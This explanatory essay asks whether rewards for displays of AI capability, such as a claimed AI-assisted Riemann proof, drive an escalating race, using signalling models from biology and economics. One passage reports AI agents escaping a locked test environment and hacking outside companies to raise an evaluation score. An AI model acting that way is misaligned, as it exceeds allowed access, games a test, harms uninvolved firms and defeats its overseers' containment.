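# Can Rewards for Displays of Capability Drive an AI Race?

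## The question and the terms it needs

AI companies compete for money, customers, staff and political attention, and they win these partly by showing in public what their systems can do. Such a display of capability can be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models), a demonstration, a solved scientific problem or a product launch. The rewards give each developer a reason to outdo the last display. The question is whether that reason is strong enough to drive an escalating race, among developers or among AI systems themselves, and what would limit the escalation.

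A display of capability from November 2026 has most of the elements of this question. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that week and raised a record $81 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

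Several audiences can reward a feat like this. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* suggested that investors might take comfort from it in a troubled market. Customers matter at least as much. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* notes that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. A developer whose newest model looks second-best could therefore lose business within months. Displays can also attract recruits, though not always to the company that made them. Alpöge himself left academia for AI after OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, released its GPT-4 model in 2023, and he then joined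 Anthropic. Governments respond too, in ways a company may not always welcome. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit hidden security flaws in widely used software, and the news pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

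None of these audiences can fully inspect an AI system. Developers keep most of the inner workings secret, and even someone with complete access could not test a general-purpose system on every task. The Riemann proof is close to the best case, since a computer can check all of it. But Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the work Claude did. A hospital can learn only a little from the proof about whether Claude will keep its records in order.

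Audiences also draw conclusions from silence. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that two rival models still under evaluation were almost certainly no match for Anthropic's best, because otherwise "we would hear about it very loudly". If buyers and investors generally reason this way, a developer with a good system has a strong incentive to publicize it.

### Building, displaying and releasing

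A developer has built a capability once it has a system that can do the task. It displays the capability by letting the public see the result, and releases it by letting outsiders use the system. A developer can build a capability without displaying it, or display it without releasing it. Alpöge had his proof on a Sunday night and held it back until the Friday. He then published the work of a version of Claude that the public could not use, according to The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery*. In July 2025, OpenAI had likewise announced a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The score came from an experimental model, and the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global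 math competition* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI held back the release of another new model after the model did badly in safety evaluations, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

A display can even occur without any underlying capability. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found published work that already solved them, and the company's researchers admitted the mistake (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

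The distinction matters because AI systems can cause harm before they are released. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule that applied only to released products would not have covered this incident.

### Three claims that can come apart

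People discussing an AI race often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that displays of capability escalate, that developers advance capability itself faster, and that safety work suffers.

Two invented companies, Aster and Birch, each have 100 researchers, of whom 75 improve capability, 20 work on safety and 5 prepare displays. Customers then start to give displays more attention. If each company uses money from its advertising budget to hire ten more people for displays, displays escalate but research continues at the same speed. If each instead moves ten people from safety to displays, displays escalate and safety work suffers, but capability still improves no faster. If investors impressed by the displays fund 30 more capability researchers and 30 more safety researchers at each company, capability improves faster and the safety staff more than doubles.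 Capability would also improve faster if both companies stopped displaying anything for fear of being copied and hurried in secret.

The claim about safety is ambiguous in another way. Safety work can suffer by losing staff and money, or it can keep growing and still fall behind the systems it is meant to make safe. Anthropic raises the second possibility in its prospectus for investors. It warns that using AI to speed up its own research may cause capabilities "to advance more rapidly than our ability" to develop safety measures, as quoted in Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. It also concedes that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. Yet the company delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training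 pause and security failures*, so competitive pressure evidently does not always win. The delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks, though, because the aim was to stop thieves from stealing the model, which is also the company's most valuable property.

### Signals, contests and races

A signal is an observable act from which others infer a quality they cannot see directly. A costly signal is one they believe because a sender who lacks the quality would have to give up more to send it, or would gain less from it. Biologists have long argued over a version of this idea, the handicap principle, and the economist Michael Spence built a mathematical model of it in which education is the signal. The Riemann proof fits the definition fairly well, because a developer with a weak system could hardly have produced it, however much it spent, without a great deal of human help. The announcement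 about the Erdős problems does not fit, because a false social media post is as easy to write as a true one. Others had to check the claim instead, and the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems objected right away.

Displays also take place in a contest, a competition in which everyone spends effort and the rewards depend on who does better than whom. Suppose Aster and Birch compete for customers worth 10 in total. A small display costs 1 and a large one costs 4. If the displays are equally large, the companies split the customers and get 5 each. If one is larger, the company that made it gets 9 and the other gets 1. The table below shows the payoffs after subtracting the cost of the displays, with Aster's first in each cell.

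| | Birch: small display | Birch: large display |
|---|---|---|
| **Aster: small display** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Aster: large display** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Aster does better with a large display whether Birch's is small (5 rather than 4) or large (1 rather than 0). The same is true for Birch, so both make large displays and get 1 each, although each would have got 4 if both had made small ones. The choice of large displays by both is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Game theorists call a table with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

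The result depends on the numbers. A large display costs 3 more than a small one, so it is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 3 extra, which requires the winner's share to exceed 8 of the 10. If the larger display won only 7, both companies would keep their displays small without any agreement.

In a race, each participant moves faster because the others do. The contest in the table is not yet a race, because Aster gains exactly 1 from going large whatever Birch does. Adding a third option, a huge display that costs 7, makes it one. Aster's best reply to a small display is still a large one, but its best reply to a large display is now a huge one, which brings 9 minus 7, or 2. Each company's step up now gives the other a reason to take the next. But if Birch goes huge, Aster does best to go small, for a payoff of 0, because matching Birch would bring 5 minus 7, a loss of 2. Birch can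 then save money by cutting back to a large display, which gives Aster a reason to go huge. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so the displays keep rising and falling but never get larger than huge.

Runaway, meaning escalation that feeds on itself, also requires the prize to grow as the displays do, or the cost to fall. The prize would grow if investors responded to each bigger display with more money, but we need evidence to know whether they do.

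More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories hold that no company can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure", and Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the payoffs, and the remedy depends on them. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would break a joint slowdown if it could. But if a company that broke it alone faced a penalty of 2, in fines or lost trust, its payoff for a lone large display would fall from 5 to 3, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. Both companies choosing small displays would then be an equilibrium, as well as both choosing large ones, and the companies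 would mainly need a way to check on each other.

### What "bounded" can mean

Escalation can stay within bounds in at least three senses, and a condition that secures one of them may do nothing for the others.

Displays can stop growing once every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, because nobody can show much more on it, though developers may go on improving their systems at full speed. Spending can also stop growing, if only because capital runs out. Anthropic alone has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, TechCentral.ie reports. But the price of having an AI model process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, so even a fixed budget buys more. The danger can stop growing only if safety work keeps up with capability or capability levels off, and neither flat displays nor flat spending guarantees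 that.

An escalation can also stop at a level that is bad for the public. The only losses in the payoff table are Aster's and Birch's. If a large display also put the public at a risk worth 3, the table would not include that risk, and neither company would choose differently. The both-large equilibrium would still be stable, but it would be worse than both-small for everyone outside the two companies.

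### The developers and the evidence

At the end of 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google with its Gemini models, Meta, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic led in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers, though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the lead could be fleeting. According to thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and its growth slowed, but a new model then put it back in the lead. Chinese companies such as Moonshot publish open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are on average only about four months behind closed ones. The companies also differ in legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial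 interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI has put off its own share sale, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed to mounting safety risks.

Formal models, experiments and measurements of real developers all provide evidence about how such companies respond to rewards for display, but each has limits. Formal models, whether of peacocks, job applicants or AI companies, establish what follows from their assumptions. In the table above, a large display is worthwhile exactly when the winner's share exceeds 8, but the model doesn't establish what share a real developer wins. Experiments can identify a cause by changing one condition at a time, though their players are volunteers or language models with little at stake, and a company's board may behave differently. Measurements of what developers do avoid that problem, but causes are hard to identify because there are few frontier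 developers (those that build the most capable systems) and almost everything about them changes at once.

Company documents need care when used as evidence. A prospectus carries legal liability, so a company has reason to list every risk it can think of. The finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. A prospectus warning about faster rivals is good evidence that the company has thought of the problem, but we can't infer much from it about how large the problem is.

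Case reports can establish who did what and when, such as OpenAI's sudden push on famous mathematical problems in September 2026, a day after a cryptic post by Alpöge. They are much weaker evidence of why. According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, Alpöge called the timing of his Riemann announcement "horrible" and rejected the cynical reading of it. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* that four days later Anthropic's shares, which it had sold at $83, touched $76. The dates alone don't show that Anthropic staged the proof for its shareholders, because Alpöge published too late to raise the price Anthropic got for its shares. Nor do they show that the proof failed to impress shareholders, because the rest of the market also did badly that week.

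## Evolutionary models of escalating displays

A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes its owner easier for predators to spot and catch, yet peahens prefer males that have one. Biologists have offered two explanations: the tail is evidence of the male's quality, or the tail and the preference for it reinforce each other, whether or not the tail is evidence of anything. A display that serves as evidence needs to grow only until choosers can tell good males from bad ones, but this limit doesn't apply when the display and the preference for it drive each other's growth.

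### Does an honest display have to be wasteful?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that an ornament is a believable sign of strength because it makes survival harder. He compared the ornament to a test. If 50 strong and 50 weak males grow long tails, and predators then kill 5 of the strong males and 35 of the weak ones, 45 of the 60 survivors are strong. A long tail on a living male is therefore good evidence of strength.

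However, a female who picks such a male will have sons with the same burden. Three early formal models failed to support Zahavi's argument, as Penn and Számadó (2019) recount in *The Handicap Principle*, and Richard Dawkins objected that the same logic would favour males with one leg and one eye. Zahavi kept his view and came to argue that waste itself makes a signal reliable, and that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste over efficiency.

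Opinion changed in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a formal model in which honest signals do evolve. He assumed that enlarging the ornament harms a weak male more than a strong one, much as education costs less able applicants more in Spence's model of the job market. Biologists took the result as proof of the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó accept Grafen's mathematics but think nearly everyone misread his result.

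For example, suppose that being taken for strong adds 10 to any male's fitness, and that growing an ornament takes away 4 from a strong male and 12 from a weak one. A strong male gains 6 overall by growing it and a weak male loses 2, so only strong males grow it. If growing it took nothing away from a strong male, a weak male would still lose 2, and the ornament would be just as believable. But if it took away 4 from both, both would grow it, and females couldn't use it to tell strong males from weak ones, however much fitness the males had given up.

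Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom pointed out in 2001 that honesty requires a cost for would-be cheats, but honest signallers need not bear it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proved this for a broad class of formal models. At equilibrium in these models, an honest signal can cost its sender any amount or even benefit the sender directly. Honesty depends on how the sender's gains and losses would change if it exaggerated its quality. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested this prediction against Zahavi's in an experiment with human participants, and the results supported trade-offs.

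Completely honest signalling may be uncommon. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) reports computer simulations in which both handicap signalling and partly honest signalling could evolve. Partly honest signalling, in which some senders bluff and receivers trust the signal only some of the time, was far more likely to emerge.

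Zahavi's version implies that every credible display of AI capability requires escalating expense, but the corrected version does not. The Riemann proof can impress outsiders whatever it cost Anthropic, as long as a developer with a weaker system would have had to spend far more. When an audience can easily check a result, as with a computer-checked proof, a display can be honest without being wasteful. If spending on displays still escalates, the need to be believed is not enough to explain it.

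### Fisher's runaway

Ronald Fisher had suggested a different mechanism in 1915 and developed it in a 1930 book. Suppose that females come to prefer slightly longer tails, perhaps because tail length was once a rough guide to health. A female who mates with a long-tailed male then tends to have long-tailed sons, who attract more mates, and daughters who share her preference. The preference spreads along with the tails, which increases the mating advantage of long-tailed males. Fisher thought that both would advance at increasing speed until the danger to the males stopped the process.

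Mark Kirkpatrick and Russell Lande modelled the idea mathematically in the early 1980s. Kirkpatrick used one gene for the ornament and one for the preference, which cannot produce a runaway, according to Mead and Arnold's review *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (2004). Lande (1981) assumed that many genes influence each trait, so that both vary continuously, and his model can produce a runaway.

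Let z be the average ornament size, counted from the size that is best for survival, and y the average strength of the females' preference for large ornaments. The selection pressure on the ornament is

s = a·y − c·z

where a measures how much the preference improves an ornamented male's mating success and c how fast the ornament's cost to survival mounts. In each generation the ornament changes by G·s, where G is the amount of heritable variation among males. Lande assumed that choosing costs a female nothing, so nothing selects for or against the preference directly. It changes all the same, by B·s, because choosy mothers mate with ornamented fathers and their offspring carry the genes for both. B measures the strength of that genetic link. (Lande's equations contain an extra factor of one half, because the selection acts on males only. Here G and B absorb it.)

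The pressure in the next generation is therefore

a·(y + B·s) − c·(z + G·s) = s·(1 + aB − cG)

If aB is smaller than cG, the pressure shrinks each generation and the ornament settles, as long as the steps are small enough not to overshoot. If aB is larger, each increase strengthens the pressure for the next one, a process called runaway.

If a = 0.5, c = 0.4 and G = 0.5, and y starts at 2 and z at 0, the initial pressure is 1. When B = 0.2, aB is 0.1, which is less than cG at 0.2, and the pressure falls by a tenth in each generation. When B = 0.6, aB is 0.3, which is more than cG, and the pressure rises by a tenth in each generation.

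| Generation | Ornament (B = 0.2) | Pressure (B = 0.2) | Ornament (B = 0.6) | Pressure (B = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 29 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.005 | 582 | 117 |

With the weaker link, the ornament approaches 5 and the preference approaches 4, where the advantage in mating (0.5 × 4) equals the disadvantage in survival (0.4 × 5). If the population had started with a preference of 4 instead of 2, its ornament would have approached 10. Every combination in which a·y equals c·z is a resting point. These points form a line, and where a species ends up on it depends partly on where it began.

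No real animal reaches 582, because an ornament's harm to survival eventually grows faster than the ornament itself. The equations assume that the harm grows only in proportion, so the runaway result is best read as an account of how escalation begins. If the pressure starts out negative, the ornament shrinks at increasing speed under the same equations.

The equations of Fisher's runaway model don't require the ornament to reflect quality. It can keep growing long after it has stopped indicating health, so the model is a clear example of displays escalating while the underlying quality stays the same.

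### When choosing has a price

A choosy female may lose time or meet a predator while she inspects males. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 how such disadvantages affect Fisher's process, and a small change to the equations illustrates the idea. Suppose the preference also shrinks by k·y in each generation, because the choosiest females leave fewer offspring. The ornament stops changing only when s is zero, but then nothing maintains the preference, so it declines. The only remaining resting point has no preference and no ornament. Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012), in *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*, note the same fragility in Kirkpatrick's formal model, where the slightest disadvantage to choosy females reduces the line of resting points to a single one without mate choice.

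However, the cost of choosing, k, must be large enough compared with the gap between aB and cG for the population to reach the resting point and the runaway to end. In the runaway example from the table, the threshold is k = 0.125. With k = 0.2, the ornament peaks at about 2 in the seventh generation and then returns towards zero in smaller and smaller swings. With k = 0.05, the swings keep growing.

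Mead and Arnold report that later work showed runaway is possible even when choice is costly, a problem theorists had once considered nearly fatal to Fisher's idea. Several formal models also produce permanent cycles in which ornaments repeatedly grow and then shrink. Pomiankowski and Iwasa (1998), in *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*, count a stable equilibrium as one of two outcomes, so "runaway" in the biological literature doesn't always mean endless growth.

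Female choice can also persist when it directly lowers a female's fitness. In the 1991 analysis, this happens if mutations damage ornaments more often than they improve them, because choosy females then always have something to gain by avoiding damaged males. More recently, Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones separated the fitness lost by searching for a mate from the fitness lost by having a preference, which earlier work had combined. In their simulations, searching lowered fitness but having a preference did not, and every type of ornament they considered evolved.

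### When rivals read the display

Antlers and horns are also displays, but their main audience is other males. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models this case formally. Each male has a signal, such as the size of his horns, and a body size that determines how much harm he can do in a fight. He behaves more aggressively towards opponents with smaller signals than his own and backs off from those with larger ones. A male with a large signal therefore wins contests and avoids some attacks. If males with large signals also tend to have large bodies, selection for larger signals makes bodies larger too. This makes attacks more dangerous, so a signal that deters them becomes more valuable.

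The process runs away when

honesty × response × threat > cost

Honesty is how much inherited body size rises with each unit of signal size. Response is how strongly males adjust their aggression to the difference between the two signals. Threat is how much more harm an aggressive opponent does for each unit of body size, and cost is the strength of natural selection against large signals. In the worked example of Moore and colleagues, response is 0.4, threat 0.2 and cost 0.05, so the product of honesty, response and threat exceeds cost when honesty is above 0.625. At an honesty of 0.4 the product is 0.032 and the signal settles, while at 0.8 it is 0.064 and signal and body size escalate together without settling. Aggression levels off in both cases, because the harm from fighting rises as everyone becomes more aggressive, while the benefit depends only on being more aggressive than the opponent.

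Runaway escalation among rivals requires an honest signal, one tied to real strength, and the strength escalates with the signal. Fisher's process, by contrast, can exaggerate an ornament that gives females no information. Applied to AI, this would mean that a benchmark that measures capability well could drive a race in capability itself, while a poor benchmark would drive only a race in scores. I give that possibility some weight, but it depends on rivals giving way to a stronger display. That is an assumption about how male animals behave, and it may not hold for AI developers.

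### What holds ornaments back in real species

There is little direct evidence on the key quantities. Mead and Arnold suspected in 2004 that settling is more common in nature than runaway, because it requires less extreme genetic values, but they found almost no measurements of how strongly selection acts on preferences. Since then, the genetic link B has turned out to be weaker than Fisher's process seems to require. Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, cite studies of jungle fowl, collared flycatchers and a fruit fly that found little or no link.

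Females tend to prefer males with larger ornaments. *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) surveyed 148 articles covering 97 species. In 34 of 40 cases where females judged males by a body part, they clearly favoured a larger one. The standard equations make growth and shrinkage equally likely, so they don't explain this bias. The paper attributes it to large ornaments being easier to notice.

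The exceptions show that choosers can limit or reverse an escalation by changing their taste, even if no male has run out of energy to grow a larger ornament. Females of one swordtail fish species normally prefer males with a long "sword", an extension of the tail fin, but they preferred shorter swords after seeing a predator. In a related species, males have lost their swords, and females find swordless males more attractive.

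Harm to males from their ornaments is harder to demonstrate than the textbook example of the peacock implies. According to Penn and Számadó, males with more developed ornaments often survive better than others, probably because only males in good condition can develop them. A healthy male might live longer still without his ornament, so comparing the survival of showy and plain males won't reveal the harm. Males' exaggerated traits may also harm females. In a beetle study discussed on Why Evolution Is True's page *sexual versus natural selection a case in beetles* (2021), the fitness of females increased as the males' mandibles became smaller.

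### How far the analogy with AI developers holds

Penn and Számadó mention attempts to extend signalling theory well beyond birds, to generosity, monumental architecture and religious rituals. Some writers on AI safety have applied Fisher's runaway to the training of a single AI system, in which an easily measured proxy can displace the real goal. Comparing the runaway to competition between companies is a different argument and needs its own support.

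Parts of the analogy fit well. Customers and investors choose among developers partly by their displays, as females choose among males. Developers also watch each other's displays, as rival males do. Displays use computing power and staff time that a company could spend on something else. Choosing also burdens the chooser in both cases. Customers have to test several AI systems and pay to switch between them, though switching is cheap without a long-term contract.

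The analogy with AI is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. In all of these formal models, harm to the animal that carries the ornament limits the ornament. A risk to the public, like the one missing from Aster's and Birch's payoffs, does not restrain a developer's displays. Choosers differ in a similar way. A female swordtail near a conspicuous male probably runs some risk from the predator herself, whereas a company that buys access to a powerful AI system is exposed to only a small part of whatever danger the system poses to everyone else.

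The account of how rivals respond may not apply to AI developers at all. In the equations of Moore and colleagues, a signal grows only because opponents back down from it, and if large signals provoked more aggression, selection would make them smaller. OpenAI's push on famous mathematical problems right after Alpöge's cryptic post looks more like a response to provocation than a sign of deterrence, though one episode can't settle the question. Displays might still deter a small developer from entering the field.

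The largest gap between these models and an AI race is inheritance. Customers do not pass on their tastes genetically, and no genetic link ties those tastes to a company's displays, so B has no literal counterpart. Unlike peacocks, companies can also plan ahead, conceal what they have or agree to stop. Finally, the equations describe averages over large populations, but a single frontier developer could make any prediction wrong by changing its strategy.

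Investors' expectations are one mechanism that might stand in for inheritance. An investor who buys shares in an impressive developer profits if later investors are impressed too, just as a female in Fisher's model has more grandchildren if the next generation of females prefers her sons as mates. However, expectations can collapse much faster than a gene pool can change.

Bailey and Moore formally model the other mechanism, in which females adjust their preferences to the males they meet, by an amount ψ for each unit of ornament. Female field crickets do something like this, becoming choosier after hearing attractive songs. Estimates of ψ for different populations of one species range from about −0.6 to 0.4, so experience can also make females less choosy. If ψ is large enough, runaway selection can occur without a genetic link between ornament and preference. Buyers of AI could behave the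 same way, with each impressive launch raising their expectations for the next.

With B set to zero, the pressure in each round is multiplied by

1 + G·(a·ψ − c)

and the escalation stays bounded if a·ψ is less than c. In terms of AI, a is the extra reward for a larger display when the audience's demands rise by one unit, ψ is how far those demands rise for each unit by which displays grow, and c is how much each unit of display adds to the cost of going further. G now stands for how quickly developers respond. As long as they don't overshoot, it affects how soon the displays reach their limit and has no influence on where the limit lies.

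The level at which displays settle depends heavily on how close a·ψ comes to c. With a = 0.5, c = 0.4 and a starting pressure of 1, displays level off at 10 if ψ is 0.6 and at 100 if ψ is 0.78. Above 0.8 they don't level off. A falling cost can have the same effect as a more demanding audience. With ψ held at 0.6, displays that would have levelled off at 10 grow without limit once c drops below 0.3.

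## Economic models of costly signals

Economists usually assume that the audience wants to know which senders are good and doesn't value displays for their own sake. It rewards a display only because good senders find it easier to produce than bad ones do. Under that assumption, there is a limit to how costly a display must be to convince the audience, and simple arithmetic is enough to find it.

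### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be. Weak applicants would produce 1 and strong ones 2. Applicants can buy education, and y units cost a weak applicant y but a strong applicant only y/2. In this example, education adds nothing to what anyone produces. The employer pays people what it expects them to produce.

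Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least y* units of education are strong and the rest are weak, so it pays them 2 and 1 respectively. Applicants then buy either nothing or exactly y*, because any additional education would add cost without raising their pay. A weak applicant buys nothing if 1 is more than 2 − y*, so y* must be above 1. A strong applicant buys y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the strong buy education, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. Spence defined an equilibrium as a set of employer beliefs that experience confirms. The beliefs determine wages, wages determine who buys education, and the employer then sees what its recruits can do.

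The cheapest signal that separates strong applicants from weak ones is finite because the reward for being taken for strong is finite. That reward is 1, so no weak applicant will pay more than 1 for it, and a requirement just above 1 unit excludes them all. Meeting it costs a strong applicant about 0.5. A higher requirement would waste more without sorting applicants any better. But an employer who demands 1.9 units may continue to do so, because no one applies with 1.2 units and shows that a lower requirement would be enough.

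Signalling can leave everybody worse off. If half the applicants are strong and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the weak get 1. The strong get 2, but their education costs them more than 0.5, so they also end up with less than 1.5.

If education becomes half as expensive for both groups, a requirement of 1.5 units no longer separates them. Meeting it would cost a weak applicant 0.75 and bring in 1, so weak applicants would meet it too, and the employer would raise the requirement after finding these recruits disappointing. To separate the groups, the requirement must now be between 2 and 4 units. The minimum has doubled, but each unit costs a strong applicant only 0.25, so they still spend 0.5 to meet it.

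The table extends Spence's example to two other changes. The reward is the extra pay for being taken for strong.

| Change | Reward | Unit cost, weak | Unit cost, strong | Cheapest separating signal | Strong applicant's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spence's numbers | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both costs halve | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The weak catch up in cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
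| The reward doubles | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest signal that separates strong senders from weak ones equals the reward divided by the weak sender's unit cost. A strong sender's spending on it equals the reward times the ratio of the strong sender's unit cost to the weak sender's. If the cost of displaying AI capability fell by 97% for every developer, as the price of processing text has, the smallest convincing display would be about 33 times as large, but spending on it would not change. Increasingly impressive displays are therefore poor evidence that developers are wasting more on them. Spending rises if the reward grows or if weaker developers' unit costs fall relative to the leaders'.

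Two other cases in Spence's paper have counterparts among benchmarks. In the first, everyone buys the same amount of education because an applicant without it would look weak, so employers can't use it to tell applicants apart. With equal numbers of strong and weak applicants, this can happen at any requirement up to 0.5. A test may be similarly uninformative if every developer publishes its results and does well. In the second, no available amount of education separates the strong from the weak. If applicants can buy only 1 unit or 3, weak applicants would buy 1 unit too, and 3 units would cost strong applicants more than they would gain. A developer that could choose only between an easy benchmark and a prohibitively expensive scientific problem would likewise be unable to set itself apart, however good its system was.

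### When only rank counts

In Spence's model, the employer has a good job for every strong applicant. Many real prizes are scarcer, so a sender has to beat someone else to get one. *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, 2009) gives examples from American universities of signalling for a better partner. Several universities in Texas have competed to build the highest climbing wall, and American universities completed about $15 billion of construction in 2006, a boom that Standard and Poor's described as an arms race.

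In one formal model, members of two groups, such as students and universities, want to pair up, and each knows only their own quality. Everyone spends money on signals, and the biggest spender in one group is matched with the biggest spender in the other, the second biggest with the second biggest, and so on. Each partner receives a benefit equal to the product of the two partners' qualities. High-quality participants therefore gain more from a better partner than low-quality participants do, so they are willing to spend more on signals even if signals cost everyone the same.

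Suppose n developers compete for one customer of quality 1, and their strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner gains an amount equal to its own strength, and the losers gain nothing but have still paid for their displays. The equations of Hoppe and colleagues then imply that a developer of strength x spends xⁿ·(n − 1)/n on its display.

| Developers | Spending at strength 1 | Spending at strength 0.5 | Average total spending | Average gain of the winner |
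|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

As the field gets more crowded, the strongest developers spend more, the middling ones nearly give up, and total spending uses up most, but never all, of what the winner gains. Hoppe and colleagues proved that the two sides together always spend less than half of the total value of the pairs. Rivals' spending can use up what they stand to gain from a better partner, but not what the partner gains from them.

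The signal in this model is the amount of money spent, regardless of what it buys. If costs fall equally for everyone, the displays therefore get bigger but spending stays the same, as in Spence's example.

Whether the sorting is worth its cost depends on how much the participants differ. With two developers and two investors whose qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sorting raises the average total value of the pairs from 1 to 1.11, while the signals cost 0.22. They would do better on average if they paired up at random without signalling, but if the others signal, each does better by signalling as well. When a few participants are far better than the rest, sorting can be worth more than it costs. The leading AI developers overtake each other so often that they are probably similar, in which case their signalling is mostly waste.

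*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models an arms race that AI itself sets off among research assistants competing for a fixed number of places in leading PhD programmes. AI tools make all the assistants more productive, so more of them earn strong recommendation letters. If 200 applicants with strong letters compete for 100 places, each has a one-in-two chance. If AI doubles the number of strong letters, the chance falls to one in four, and the same number get in despite producing more work. Wang also considers tools that help weaker assistants most, which makes strong work a less reliable sign of ability. Supervisors who want admissions committees to keep trusting their letters then have to judge assistants by work that AI can't easily do for them, such as coming up with original ideas.

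Much of Wang's argument is verbal, and Wang does not estimate how much of the productivity gain the competition destroys. The best evidence for the argument predates generative AI. Wang cites research by Card and DellaVigna on the five leading economics journals, where annual submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s while the number of published articles fell. Acceptance rates dropped from about 15% to 6%, and the average article became nearly three times as long.

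A striking demonstration can bring in companies that had never paid for AI, so one developer can gain customers without taking them from another. Competition for the top of a leaderboard is closer to zero-sum, since only one AI model can hold that place.

### Inflated results that fool nobody

A sender can also escalate without convincing anyone. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) analyses a manager whose ability the market estimates from results. Future pay depends on that estimate, so the manager has a reason to improve today's results by means the market can't observe. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects mathematical errors in the paper without qualitatively changing its results.

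Aster, one of the two invented companies from earlier, has a system that deserves a score of 70 on some benchmark. Aster can secretly add points through benchmark-specific tuning, which is training that raises the score without raising general ability to match. Adding e points costs e²/2, and Aster gains 6 for each point that buyers add to their estimate of the system. Aster keeps adding points until the next one would cost more than 6, so it adds 6 points at a total cost of 18. Buyers can work this out too, so they subtract 6 from every score they see and read Aster's reported 76 as 70.

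If Aster stopped, it would save 18. But buyers would still subtract 6 and read its honest 70 as 64, which would cost it 36. Economists call this signal jamming. All the senders inflate their results and nobody is fooled, but any sender that stopped alone would lose more than it saved.

The inflation is limited to 6 points in the example, but it responds to a fall in cost quite differently from Spence's signal. If the cost of tuning halves, to e²/4 for e points, Aster adds 12 points and spends 36, twice as much as before. In Spence's example, a signal only has to be too expensive for the weak to match, and a stronger signal gains nothing. In signal jamming, every further point raises the buyers' estimate, so cheaper inflation leads to more waste.

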